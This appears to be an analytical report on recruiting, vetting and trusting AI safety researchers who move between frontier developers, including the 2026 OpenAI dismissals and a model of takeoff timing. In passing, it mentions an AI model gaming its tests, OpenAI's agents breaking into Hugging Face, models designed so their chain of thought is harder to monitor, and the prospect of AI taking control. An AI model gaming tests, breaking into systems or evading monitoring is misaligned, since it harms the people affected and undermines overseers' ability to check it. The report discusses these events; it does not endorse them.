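Vetting new recruits also does nothing to reduce the risk from people who already have the most access. *Help wanted* quotes Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, as saying that security teams "don't have a veto" over executives. A former security chief at ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, estimated that 90% of companies ignore the risk that a spy might befriend an executive. A developer has its priorities backwards if it makes a junior safety researcher wait three months while its executives ignore security advice.

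Even the strictest vetting would miss some people. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that protecting against all insider threats was close to impossible. Time and money spent on stricter vetting also can't be spent on keeping outsiders out. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of the company's internal systems, according to Reuters.

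On balance, the evidence favours fairly quick checks before the start date, tight control of the most dangerous systems, and monitoring throughout employment. This would also suit people who move between developers, since it puts less of the burden on their first weeks. But if a job requires access to weights or to models without safeguards from the first day, the company should finish a thorough check first.

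### Staged access

A developer can let a recruit start before it has finished vetting her, and give her more access as the checks come back. For a researcher who tests dangerous capabilities, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What she can use | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Published research and released models | Design tests and find weaknesses in existing ones |
| Basic checks complete | Internal models with normal safeguards | Run tests and compare results with colleagues |
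| Full checks complete | Unreleased models and sensitive results | Advise on whether a model is safe to release |
| Specific need approved | Models without safeguards, for a limited time | Measure the worst that a model could do |

Very few safety researchers need to copy a model's weights, so the table doesn't include them. A researcher can usually test a model by sending it questions through a system that records them.

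Staged access works only if the company sets a deadline for each stage. Without deadlines, a manager busy with a launch may leave a recruit at the second stage for a year, and she may not know whether the company distrusts her or has forgotten. The offer letter could say when each check should finish, who decides, and whom she can ask if it is late. She should have these details before she resigns, because a safety role without access to unreleased models might not be worth moving for.

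In the meantime, the recruit could write tests and ask a colleague with fuller access to run them and send her a summary of the results. This is slower than running them herself, and the summary might leave out an odd response, but she would be contributing to decisions about the newest model within weeks. The method also leaves a record of what she proposed and what she saw, which helps with the lawyers' worry about a rival's secrets.

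Companies that handle weapons technology have had similar arrangements for foreign staff for decades. In a technology control plan, a firm specifies which employees may see which controlled information and how it will keep that information from everyone else. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the original version of the Homeland Security Newswire article, argues that AI developers could adapt these plans instead of excluding foreign researchers. If Anthropic had had an approved plan by June 2026, it might have had a better case for keeping some of its foreign safety staff working on the two models. The Commerce Department could still have refused, because its letter covered every foreign person.

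### Vetting people before they need to move

The easiest delay to avoid comes from starting vetting late. Suppose a background check takes eight weeks and a decision about sensitive access takes another four. A researcher in San Francisco would be unwise to resign before passing the check, so she waits eight weeks, gives two weeks' notice, starts work and gets access four weeks later, 14 weeks after accepting the offer. If she had already passed the check and the company began its access decision on the day she accepted, she could have full access after four weeks.

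The durations are assumptions, but the saving comes from the order of events and would exist with other numbers. It would be much smaller in London, because a researcher there may have to wait a year under garden leave and a non-compete clause, which gives her new employer time to finish every check.

Someone would have to vet researchers before they apply for a job. A developer could vet a few researchers it hopes to recruit, but those researchers might not want their employer's competitor to examine their finances, and their employer might take their consent as a sign that they were leaving. An independent body that vetted safety researchers from every developer would avoid this problem, because being on its list would reveal nothing about anyone's plans.

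Government agencies could do the same under NSPM-11. They have more information than a private body, but their record on speed is discouraging. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing federal hiring and clearance procedures can't bring in outside AI experts as quickly as a national security crisis would require. The comparison is limited, because a developer doesn't need to get its researchers government clearances and a private check can be much simpler. But if companies began to require clearances for safety staff, as OpenAI does for its senior investigator, they would face the government's delays and shut out most foreign researchers.

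If every frontier developer relied on the same shared list, one mistake could end a researcher's career at all of them, whereas today someone wrongly rejected by one company can apply to another. A company might also be tempted to report a troublesome critic as a security risk. The body running the list would need to tell people why it had refused them, as far as it safely could, and let them appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. It should record only the result of each check and leave hiring decisions to the companies.

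Even a researcher who had passed vetting would need new checks from time to time, because debts, relationships and loyalties change. In an emergency, the new employer could accept a two-year-old approval for the early stages of access and update it while she worked.

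## Losing trust at one company and gaining it at another

A new safety researcher can get access to a company's building and systems by passing a background check, but she needs her managers and colleagues to trust her before she can influence what the company does. Most of the trust she earned at her last job doesn't transfer to the new one.

### What trust gives a safety researcher

Inside a developer, trust gives a safety researcher four practical things:

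- Access to unreleased models, because tests on a model that is already on sale come too late to affect its launch.
- Enough computing power to run her experiments.
- A hearing before launch decisions, from people who can delay the launch.
- Colleagues who share bad news, such as an engineer who mentions a strange training run before anyone has written it up.

Managers can approve access and computing power, and a recruit can ask for both in her offer letter. Trust is harder to promise, because a manager can invite her to launch meetings but can't make the people there believe her. An engineer will volunteer an embarrassing result only if he expects her to treat it fairly, and he learns what to expect mainly by seeing how she treats other people's results.

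A safety researcher who moves to a rival company can't take much of her access or trust with her. Her access ends by her last day, and her record of good judgement mostly concerns models she can't discuss. Suppose she correctly warned twice that an unreleased model was gaming its tests. Her old managers would take a third warning seriously. Her new managers know only where she worked, and she would break her promise of secrecy if she showed them the evidence. Her old managers could vouch for her, but they now compete with her new employer.

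A researcher who changes companies still has her published work and the good opinion of former colleagues already at the new company. This helps explain why researchers so often follow people they know.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all had central roles in its safety work. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when that evaluator investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led the program that produced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

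The dispute grew out of a question about model design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed designing models that would reason for longer but write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

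*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni then posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In August, Balesni and others at the company wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

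On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

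A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI first said that three people, whom it didn't name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", AFP reported in The Standard. Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking anything to The Information and pointed out that the article had undermined their work on limits for such designs. They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for how staff may work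 with outside safety groups.

On 9 October OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

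### What remains disputed

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information | A pretext; Korbak and Balesni blame their safety advocacy |
| Contact with outsiders | Some went through channels it hadn't approved | It was part of their jobs, and they followed the rules of the time |
| Disappearing messages | It had not approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason | A basic security practice |
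| The executive's inbox | Access to the inbox wasn't itself the problem | OpenAI told Wang that this was why it dismissed her |
| The leak to The Information | Its public statements don't accuse the three of it | None of them was the source |

Public criticism alone is unlikely to explain the dismissals. On 11 September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for slower AI development, and there is no sign that the company punished them as a group. Unlike other critics, Korbak and Balesni were in regular contact with outside researchers while the company was looking for the source of a leak.

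If either man had shared the design of an unreleased model, most companies would have fired him. Even Anthropic, which has since given METR wide access, tells its staff not to share model architectures with it. But OpenAI has published no evidence that either man did this, and Korbak says the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The disappearing messages don't settle whether it happened, because careful people use them routinely. Such messages also erase the record that might have cleared him.

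Wang's dismissal is harder to explain. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. According to her account, reported by Financial Express, she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. If the access wasn't the problem, OpenAI may have been concerned about what happened to something she read. The letter mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo" and criticises the company for never raising the matter with the three.

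OpenAI may have good reasons to stay silent, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. But its silence means outsiders can't check its account and remaining staff can't tell which behaviour to avoid. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. That fear would harm safety even if all three dismissals were justified, because people who aren't sure of the rules tend to say less.

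Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, was arrested eight days after the dismissals, although an account in The Free Press Journal puts the arrest before them. The arrest therefore can't have caused the dismissals. The announcement followed on 13 October, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. Staff had found the recorder shortly before the dismissals, but investigators had probably already looked at the researchers' phones by then.

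It isn't clear where the three will work next. In November they were publicly criticising OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* still identified Balesni only as formerly of OpenAI. Greenblatt has moved from Redwood to METR, which evidently didn't share OpenAI's suspicions. But METR isn't a competitor, and a rival developer would take a larger risk with its own secrets.

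A rival that wanted to hire Korbak could ask METR's staff how he had handled confidential material, since they saw his work from outside OpenAI. It could also start him on projects that don't involve model designs. It probably can't learn OpenAI's full reasons, because OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

### The dismissals of April 2024

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people to be pushed out of OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". In the best-known earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says that Izmailov had spent time there before moving to research on reasoning, and that it wasn't clear what the two were supposed to have leaked.

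*OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Aschenbrenner's detailed account of his side. He says he wrote an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing model weights and research secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety, the superalignment team's loyalty and what he did when the board tried to remove Altman.

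Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. Izmailov's account is much less well known and may be different.

In both sets of dismissals, OpenAI's complaint was about confidential information. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni had all recently pressed senior people about safety or security, and all three needed outside researchers for their work. The 2026 letter describes close communication with METR as essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation. Safety researchers can therefore lose their employer's trust through the same actions that earn the trust of outsiders.

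Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act cost him his job, whereas Korbak says he got no specifics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the explicit reason made OpenAI look worse in 2024, and suggests this may have affected how it handled the later case.

In both cases, each side could be partly right. A company that already distrusts a researcher will look harder for a breach of its rules and forgive less when it finds one. The researcher may have broken a rule, but might still have kept her job if she had been less troublesome.

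A company with roughly 200 safety staff has had five known dismissals in two and a half years, so most researchers face little risk. The risk is probably much higher for the few whose work depends on talking to outsiders. They should get written permission, including for the app they use, and keep a copy on the company's systems of what they share. Balesni says he had authorisation and checked with his managers throughout. If that authorisation was in writing, he is in a much stronger position with his next employer.

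### What the board crisis did to safety staff

The questions about Aschenbrenner's loyalty concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back days later. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner, Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe apparently didn't sign, though Leike called on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024.

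This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Transformer's article covered people who had left and had no reason to list those who refused to sign but stayed. But when nearly everyone signs, the few who don't stand out, and Aschenbrenner's account suggests that OpenAI's investigators still cared about a refusal to sign months later.

Staff accounts suggest that the crisis deepened an existing distrust. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he had begun to worry about OpenAI's culture before the crisis, and that the removal of three board members who focused on AGI safety largely confirmed his concerns. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence over what staff could publish. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some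 time" before he reached a breaking point.

Kokotajlo and Leike had both resigned and had reason to explain their decisions in principled terms. Their accounts do match those of insiders who told The Decoder in 2024 that safety teams were losing confidence in Altman. But staff who still trusted him had less reason to talk to reporters.

After the crisis, OpenAI's safety staff could still use the company's models and attend its meetings, but they had fewer people to turn to if a meeting went badly. That was probably their most practical loss. Before the crisis, a safety researcher who thought managers were ignoring her could hope that Ilya Sutskever or a sympathetic board member would listen. Afterwards, Sutskever was absent and those board members were gone. Transformer, citing The Washington Post, adds that the investigation into Altman's firing gave employees no way to share information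 confidentially.

The crisis also shows how much a researcher's standing can depend on one or two powerful allies. Someone choosing between offers should ask who would listen to her if her manager left.

### How newcomers gain standing

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had gained its trust unusually fast. Korbak and Balesni joined after leading a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The three therefore arrived as recognised experts on a problem OpenAI needed to solve, and some of its leaders already knew their work.

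They had also built reputations elsewhere. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025.

In less than two years, Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and helped find out why its newest models had become harder to monitor. Wang was running part of the safety cases program, and Balesni could take a proposal to a board member. The researchers described these roles themselves in a letter defending their record, but OpenAI's reply supports their account. The company wrote that it had "placed enormous trust in them".

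Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic straight into a senior post at OpenAI. He had a team and clear responsibility for catastrophic risks from the first day, but after about five months OpenAI divided that responsibility among other people. There is little public evidence of what he had changed by then.

Leike joined former colleagues at Anthropic in 2024 and was managing a team there 20 months later. His role lasted longer than Scandinaro's, but this doesn't prove that he had more influence, because outsiders can't tell whether he could have delayed a launch in his first year.

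One plausible reason for the difference between the two men's experiences is that Scandinaro's authority came mostly from his post, which OpenAI could reorganise. Leike's standing would probably have survived a change of title, because it came partly from people who had known his work for years. But two careers can't establish a rule, and the companies differed as much as the men did.

A developer can also give a new hire direct access to its senior leadership. When OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph in January 2026, it had him report directly to Fidji Simo, one of its most senior executives, according to Bloomberg Law. Zoph isn't a safety researcher, but a senior safety recruit could reasonably ask for the same arrangement.

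### Long service or a senior appointment

One view is that researchers need years at a company to gain real influence. Someone who has worked through several launches knows who makes the decisions, which deadlines can move and which odd test results usually turn out to be harmless. Her colleagues have seen her be right, and admit it when she was wrong. If a newcomer and a ten-year veteran object to a launch on the same evidence, managers may well delay it only for the veteran.

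Long service hasn't protected people at OpenAI from losing influence. Sutskever, a co-founder, lost his after one vote. Joshua Achiam spent nine years at the company and ended in a job that reportedly gave him no say over launches. Long service can also make people less willing to object, because they have more friends and unvested shares at stake.

The opposite view is that a senior outsider has the most leverage. The company has announced her appointment and would be embarrassed if she resigned within months. She isn't yet attached to its past decisions, and she can compare its methods with those of a rival. She can also make demands before she signs, when the company would lose a recruit it badly wants if it refused.

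Paul Christiano's position gives this view some support. He helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI, then left and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which was among the recipients of the three dismissed researchers' letter. According to Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish report on a lecture he gave in Toronto, he sees a significant risk that AI systems will take control from people within six to twelve months. Few employees with that opinion have a formal role in overseeing a frontier developer, and Christiano gained his after he had left OpenAI.

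Christiano had both earlier service and an outside reputation, so his case doesn't clearly favour either view. A seat on a committee also doesn't mean that engineers will tell him about a strange training run.

Length of service seems to matter most for hearing about problems, while seniority matters most for getting something done about them. An outsider's leverage also fades once the announcement of her hiring is old news and her shares have started to vest, because the company has less reason to worry that she will leave. She should get her powers written down in her first months, or preferably while negotiating the job. These might include a place at launch reviews, a fixed computing budget and the right to take a disagreement to the board. If she has former colleagues at the company, they can tell her which promises it usually keeps.

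Researchers who leave early give up the chance to find out how much influence they would have had. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic after four months, later told an audience at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had made the right decision. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he still thought he might have done more good by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back to an AI company. If he did, his new colleagues would know that he had resigned in public. Some would trust him less, and others might be more willing to bring him bad news.

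### Signs that a new hire lacks real access

A new hire may find it hard to tell whether she has real access, because she doesn't know what she isn't seeing. One comparison is the terms developers give outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

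OpenAI's terms for four assessors, announced in November, were narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors got access to some internal models and training records but not to the company's Slack messages. Apollo, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued that such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

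Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to tell readers so.

Some of these limits are reasonable for visitors who will leave in a few months. They would be a bad sign for an employee hired to judge whether models are safe. A recruit should worry if several of these are still true after about six months:

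- She sees summaries of test results but can't open the raw data.
- She learns about a new model when the rest of the company does, or from the press.
- Managers ask for her opinion after they have set the launch date.
- The team whose product she might delay decides how much computing power she gets.
- She needs permission to talk to the people who trained the model.
- Nobody tells her what happened to her recommendations.
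- Colleagues bring her finished reports but never a half-understood problem.
- Her manager can't say when a restriction will end, or who could lift it.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Lawyers may be keeping her away from subjects she worked on at a rival, or a background check may be late. But when a restriction is temporary, someone is normally willing to tell her the reason for it and when it will end.

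Before anything urgent happens, she can also test her access by asking to see the raw results behind a recent launch decision and to talk to someone who argued against it. A company that trusts her should be able to arrange both within a week or two. If it can't, she is better off learning that before a dispute over the next model.

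## How long a move takes and whether it could be made in time

When safety researchers have moved between companies in California, news of the next job has come about two weeks after they left the old one. The real delay is longer because it also includes the earlier talks and the time a newcomer needs to become useful.

### The dates of real moves

| Person | Move | Exit | Next job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
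| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Announced 15 May 2024 | Announced 28 May 2024 | 13 days |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic | Planned for the end of 2025 | Had joined by 15 January 2026 | About two weeks |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | Last day 31 October 2025 | Due to start in mid-November | About two weeks |
| Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI | Dismissed 14 January 2026 | Announced the same day | None |
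| John Jumper | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Became public in 2026 | Probably 2027 | Months |

Only Leike and Vallone were safety researchers moving between frontier developers, so there is little evidence for the two-week figure. Leike's gap is also measured between two announcements, and Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) gave no starting date. Zoph and Jumper don't work on safety, but their moves show how short and how long the wait can be.

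Outsiders can seldom tell when a new hire first did something useful. Carlsmith is an exception. In January 2026, about two months after he was due to start, Anthropic published a new version of Claude's written specification that credits him as one of its writers. He had written about related questions for years and brought no rival's secrets with him, so someone from OpenAI might have needed longer.

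### Adding up the steps

The table below gives the number of weeks from the day a researcher decides to leave until she first does useful work on the new employer's unreleased models. S marks a figure that comes from a reported case, contract or custom, and A marks an assumption.

| Step | Low | Typical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an offer | 1 A | 4 A | 12 A |
| Passing a background check before resigning | 0 A | 4 A | 8 A |
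| Waiting for shares to vest | 0 S | 0 A | 13 S |
| Signing exit papers | 0 S | 0 A | 0 A |
| Notice in California | 0 S | 2 S | 2 A |
| Notice and non-compete in London | 13 S | 26 S | 52 S |
| First day to first useful work | 2 A | 8 A | 26 A |
| **Total for California** | **3** | **18** | **61** |
| **Total for London** | **16** | **42** | **111** |

Thirteen weeks is the longest anyone would wait for the next vesting date under quarterly vesting, and some people, such as Jacob Coxon, don't wait at all. Exit papers add no time because a leaver can usually sign them after starting elsewhere. The London figures run from the three months that one DeepMind leaver served to the full year that others reported. Treating six months as typical is a judgement, since nobody has published how many DeepMind staff have each term. The 26 weeks at the end allow for a cautious employer that keeps a recruit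 off her own subject for half a year.

A typical move takes about four months in California and ten in London. Most of the inputs to these estimates are assumptions, so either total could easily be wrong by half. The gap of about six months is more reliable because it comes almost entirely from notice and non-compete terms.

The high totals are unlikely because every step would have to go badly. In London, garden leave also overlaps with the new employer's checks, and a long wait makes old secrets less of a problem. But the table covers only the time until a recruit starts useful work. A recruit who can test a model may still need months before managers would delay a launch on her advice.

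### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks which model scores highest on an index built from more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks and never for more than 98 days.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco starts looking for a job at a rival developer on the day that developer's model takes first place. If each leading model stays in first place for the median time, the lead will have changed twice before she starts doing useful work there.

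Following the lead is less hopeless than this suggests, because a company often replaces its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch's scores also seem to put OpenAI ahead from 11 December 2025 until at least the middle of June 2026, with a series of models. Google had led for only 23 days before that. A typical California move would fit within the longer of these company leads, but a typical London move would not fit within any of them.

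Many of the leads were also tiny. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error. When OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026, OpenAI's model scored 0.3 points higher on a scale where the best models scored about 156.

It has since become harder to say who leads. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first on Epoch's index and in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by 23 October Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind.

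Other rankings place the same models in different orders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes in blind comparisons, Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the week to 22 November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

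While the companies are this close in capability, a safety researcher gains little by moving to the leading one, because her current employer's next model will be about as dangerous as the leader's. Moving would matter much more if one company pulled clearly ahead and stayed there. A fast takeoff could produce such a lead, since the first company to automate its own research might improve faster than the rest.

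### How much of a takeoff would be left

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional leading company has an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. The dates are speculative, but the intervals between them are useful to compare with the time a move takes.

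A researcher in San Francisco who decided to move in March would be useful by early July, about five months before the takeoff ended in December. If she waited until August, she would not be useful until December. Her colleague in London would be too late even if he decided in March, because he would need ten months and would not be useful until January.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress within the following year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. In a takeoff lasting exactly a year, a typical move in California would take a third of the time and one in London about four-fifths.

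Both comparisons assume that the researcher notices the takeoff when it begins. Noticing it a month late delays the move as much as a month of garden leave does.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how these delays affect the choice of employer:

**Value of joining one company now = p + (1 − p) × s × max(0, 1 − d/T)**

A value of 1 means the researcher works at the leading company, with full influence, for all the time that matters. The company she joins first will lead with probability p. If another company leads instead, she moves there, keeps a share s of her influence and loses the first d of the T months left. The "max" stops the value of a late move from falling below zero.

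The California column uses p = 0.4, s = 0.5 and a delay of d = 4 months. The next column, for London, changes only the delay, to 10 months. The delays come from the duration table, and the other numbers are invented.

| Time left (T) | California (d = 4) | London (d = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 12 months | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 0.40 | 0.40 |

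The chance to move later raises the California value from 0.40 to 0.65 when 24 months are left, but adds nothing when only three months are left. At that point the value depends only on whether the researcher had already joined the right company.

In the model, which kind of friction matters more depends on how much time is left. With six months left, halving the delay to two months raises the value from 0.50 to 0.60, while raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 raises it to 0.56. With 24 months left, the same increase in s brings the value to 0.80, while halving the delay brings it to about 0.68. A researcher should therefore care more about speed if she expects a fast takeoff, and more about how much influence she would keep if she expects a slow one.

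Each assumption could be wrong. The value of p is based on the assumptions that exactly one company leads and that safety work elsewhere has no value. If three developers remain equally advanced, a researcher at any of them is already doing work that matters, so the model undervalues staying. Her own work could also change p, since some safety research makes AI models more useful.

The value of s assumes that moving reduces a researcher's influence by a fixed share. Leike joined people who already knew his work and may have lost little. A recruit whom nobody at the new company knows could lose nearly all of her influence, and someone whose managers ignored her might gain influence by moving. The formula also assumes that a researcher has full influence at the first company from her first day, which overstates the influence of anyone who has just joined.

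The delay may depend on the time left. A company in an emergency could hire someone in a day or refuse to hire anyone.

The formula also gives each month the same value. Someone who arrives halfway through has missed the most important decision if it is what goals to train into the first system that automates research, but may have missed nothing if it is whether to release the final system. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the difference between them could change the answer more than a few weeks' difference in d.

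The model leaves out whether she should help a frontier developer at all.

### Joining early

If takeoff is short, the formula makes it better to join the likely leader before anyone is sure it will lead. Carlsmith gives the most careful public account of a decision like this, though he didn't choose Anthropic for its ranking.

Carlsmith thought his background suited work on Claude's character, which he expected to matter more as models became superhuman. He also wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had written about. He argued that a frontier developer can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models, sharing credible evidence of danger and showing that careful practices are workable. He judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that the benefits probably outweighed its part in speeding up the race.

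He thought the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He also believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence anyway could justify trying to build it. But he thought a safety researcher could still do good by improving a company that the world would be better without.

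Carlsmith considered the objection that so many safety-minded people have gone to Anthropic that they may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and that they could all be in the wrong place at once. He agreed that this was a real concern but decided to go there anyway, because the job there suited him best and he would have more colleagues with the same interests. Others can reason the same way, and each may be right about their own job while the field becomes more concentrated than any of them would choose.

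Carlsmith also tried to stay free to leave. Before joining, he arranged to be able to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his work there, and he planned to keep his finances comfortable even if he left or his shares lost their value. One reader asked why he would take equity at all, when his advice could affect its price. An Anthropic employee replied that equity had never noticeably affected their arguments inside the company, and that the people around them were a much stronger influence. Another reader fairly pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, which applies to the influence of colleagues too.

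### The belief that one's own company must stay ahead

Zarkesh (2026), a former colleague of Carlsmith's, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026, partly because he was no longer sure the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

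His argument starts from a belief he once shared, that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. If that is true, keeping the company ahead does good in itself, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He saw Anthropic at first doubt whether it should make models more capable at all, later aim to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually come to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

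Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic thought leading on safety required building advanced models.

Zarkesh adds that a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would weaken its excuse for racing. He found this uncomfortable to think about while he worked there, and says he only recognised how much he had been rationalising after he left.

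In the illustrative model too, safety staff have more reason to want their own employer to win when it is harder for them to move. With three months left, the value of a researcher's plan equals p, her company's chance of leading, so raising p by 0.10 adds 0.10 to that value. With 24 months left, the same increase adds only about 0.06, because she could still move.

Dario Amodei has announced steps to slow the development of Anthropic's next model, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. He calls his case for leading by example a "race to the top". Zarkesh credits the company with letting in outside evaluators, delaying a major training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Those actions suggest that Anthropic thinks about more than staying ahead.

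His case is also one person's account, and distrust of a rival can be reasonable. OpenAI's treatment of departing staff in 2024 gave people at Anthropic reason to distrust it. Zarkesh accepts that this distrust has a history but thinks it now gets in the way. He points to OpenAI's decision to publish its base models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Companies guard these figures closely and could use them to agree on a pace of development. He concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company.

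Zarkesh's argument suggests that safety researchers who join the likely leader should decide beforehand what would make them leave, as Carlsmith did, because their judgement may change once they are inside. It doesn't show that researchers should avoid joining.

### Concentrating or spreading out

Suppose 100 safety researchers can choose among four companies whose chances of leading are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the takeoff will be too fast for anyone to move. Concentration puts more researchers at the leading company on average, with 40 there if all 100 join the favourite and 30 if they spread out in proportion to the odds.

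But that average of 40 comes from a 40% chance of having everyone in the right place and a 60% chance of having nobody there. The first few researchers at a company probably matter more than the last few, since they can catch the most obvious dangers. Suppose a team's value grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people achieve twice as much as 25. Concentrating the researchers then gives an expected value of 4.0, and spreading them in proportion gives 5.4.

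The square root is only a guess at how quickly returns diminish. Very small teams may achieve almost nothing, because two or three people can't test a model thoroughly or win many arguments. If so, the ten people at the developer least likely to lead might do more good elsewhere. Even then, a few good-sized teams would usually be better than a single enormous one.

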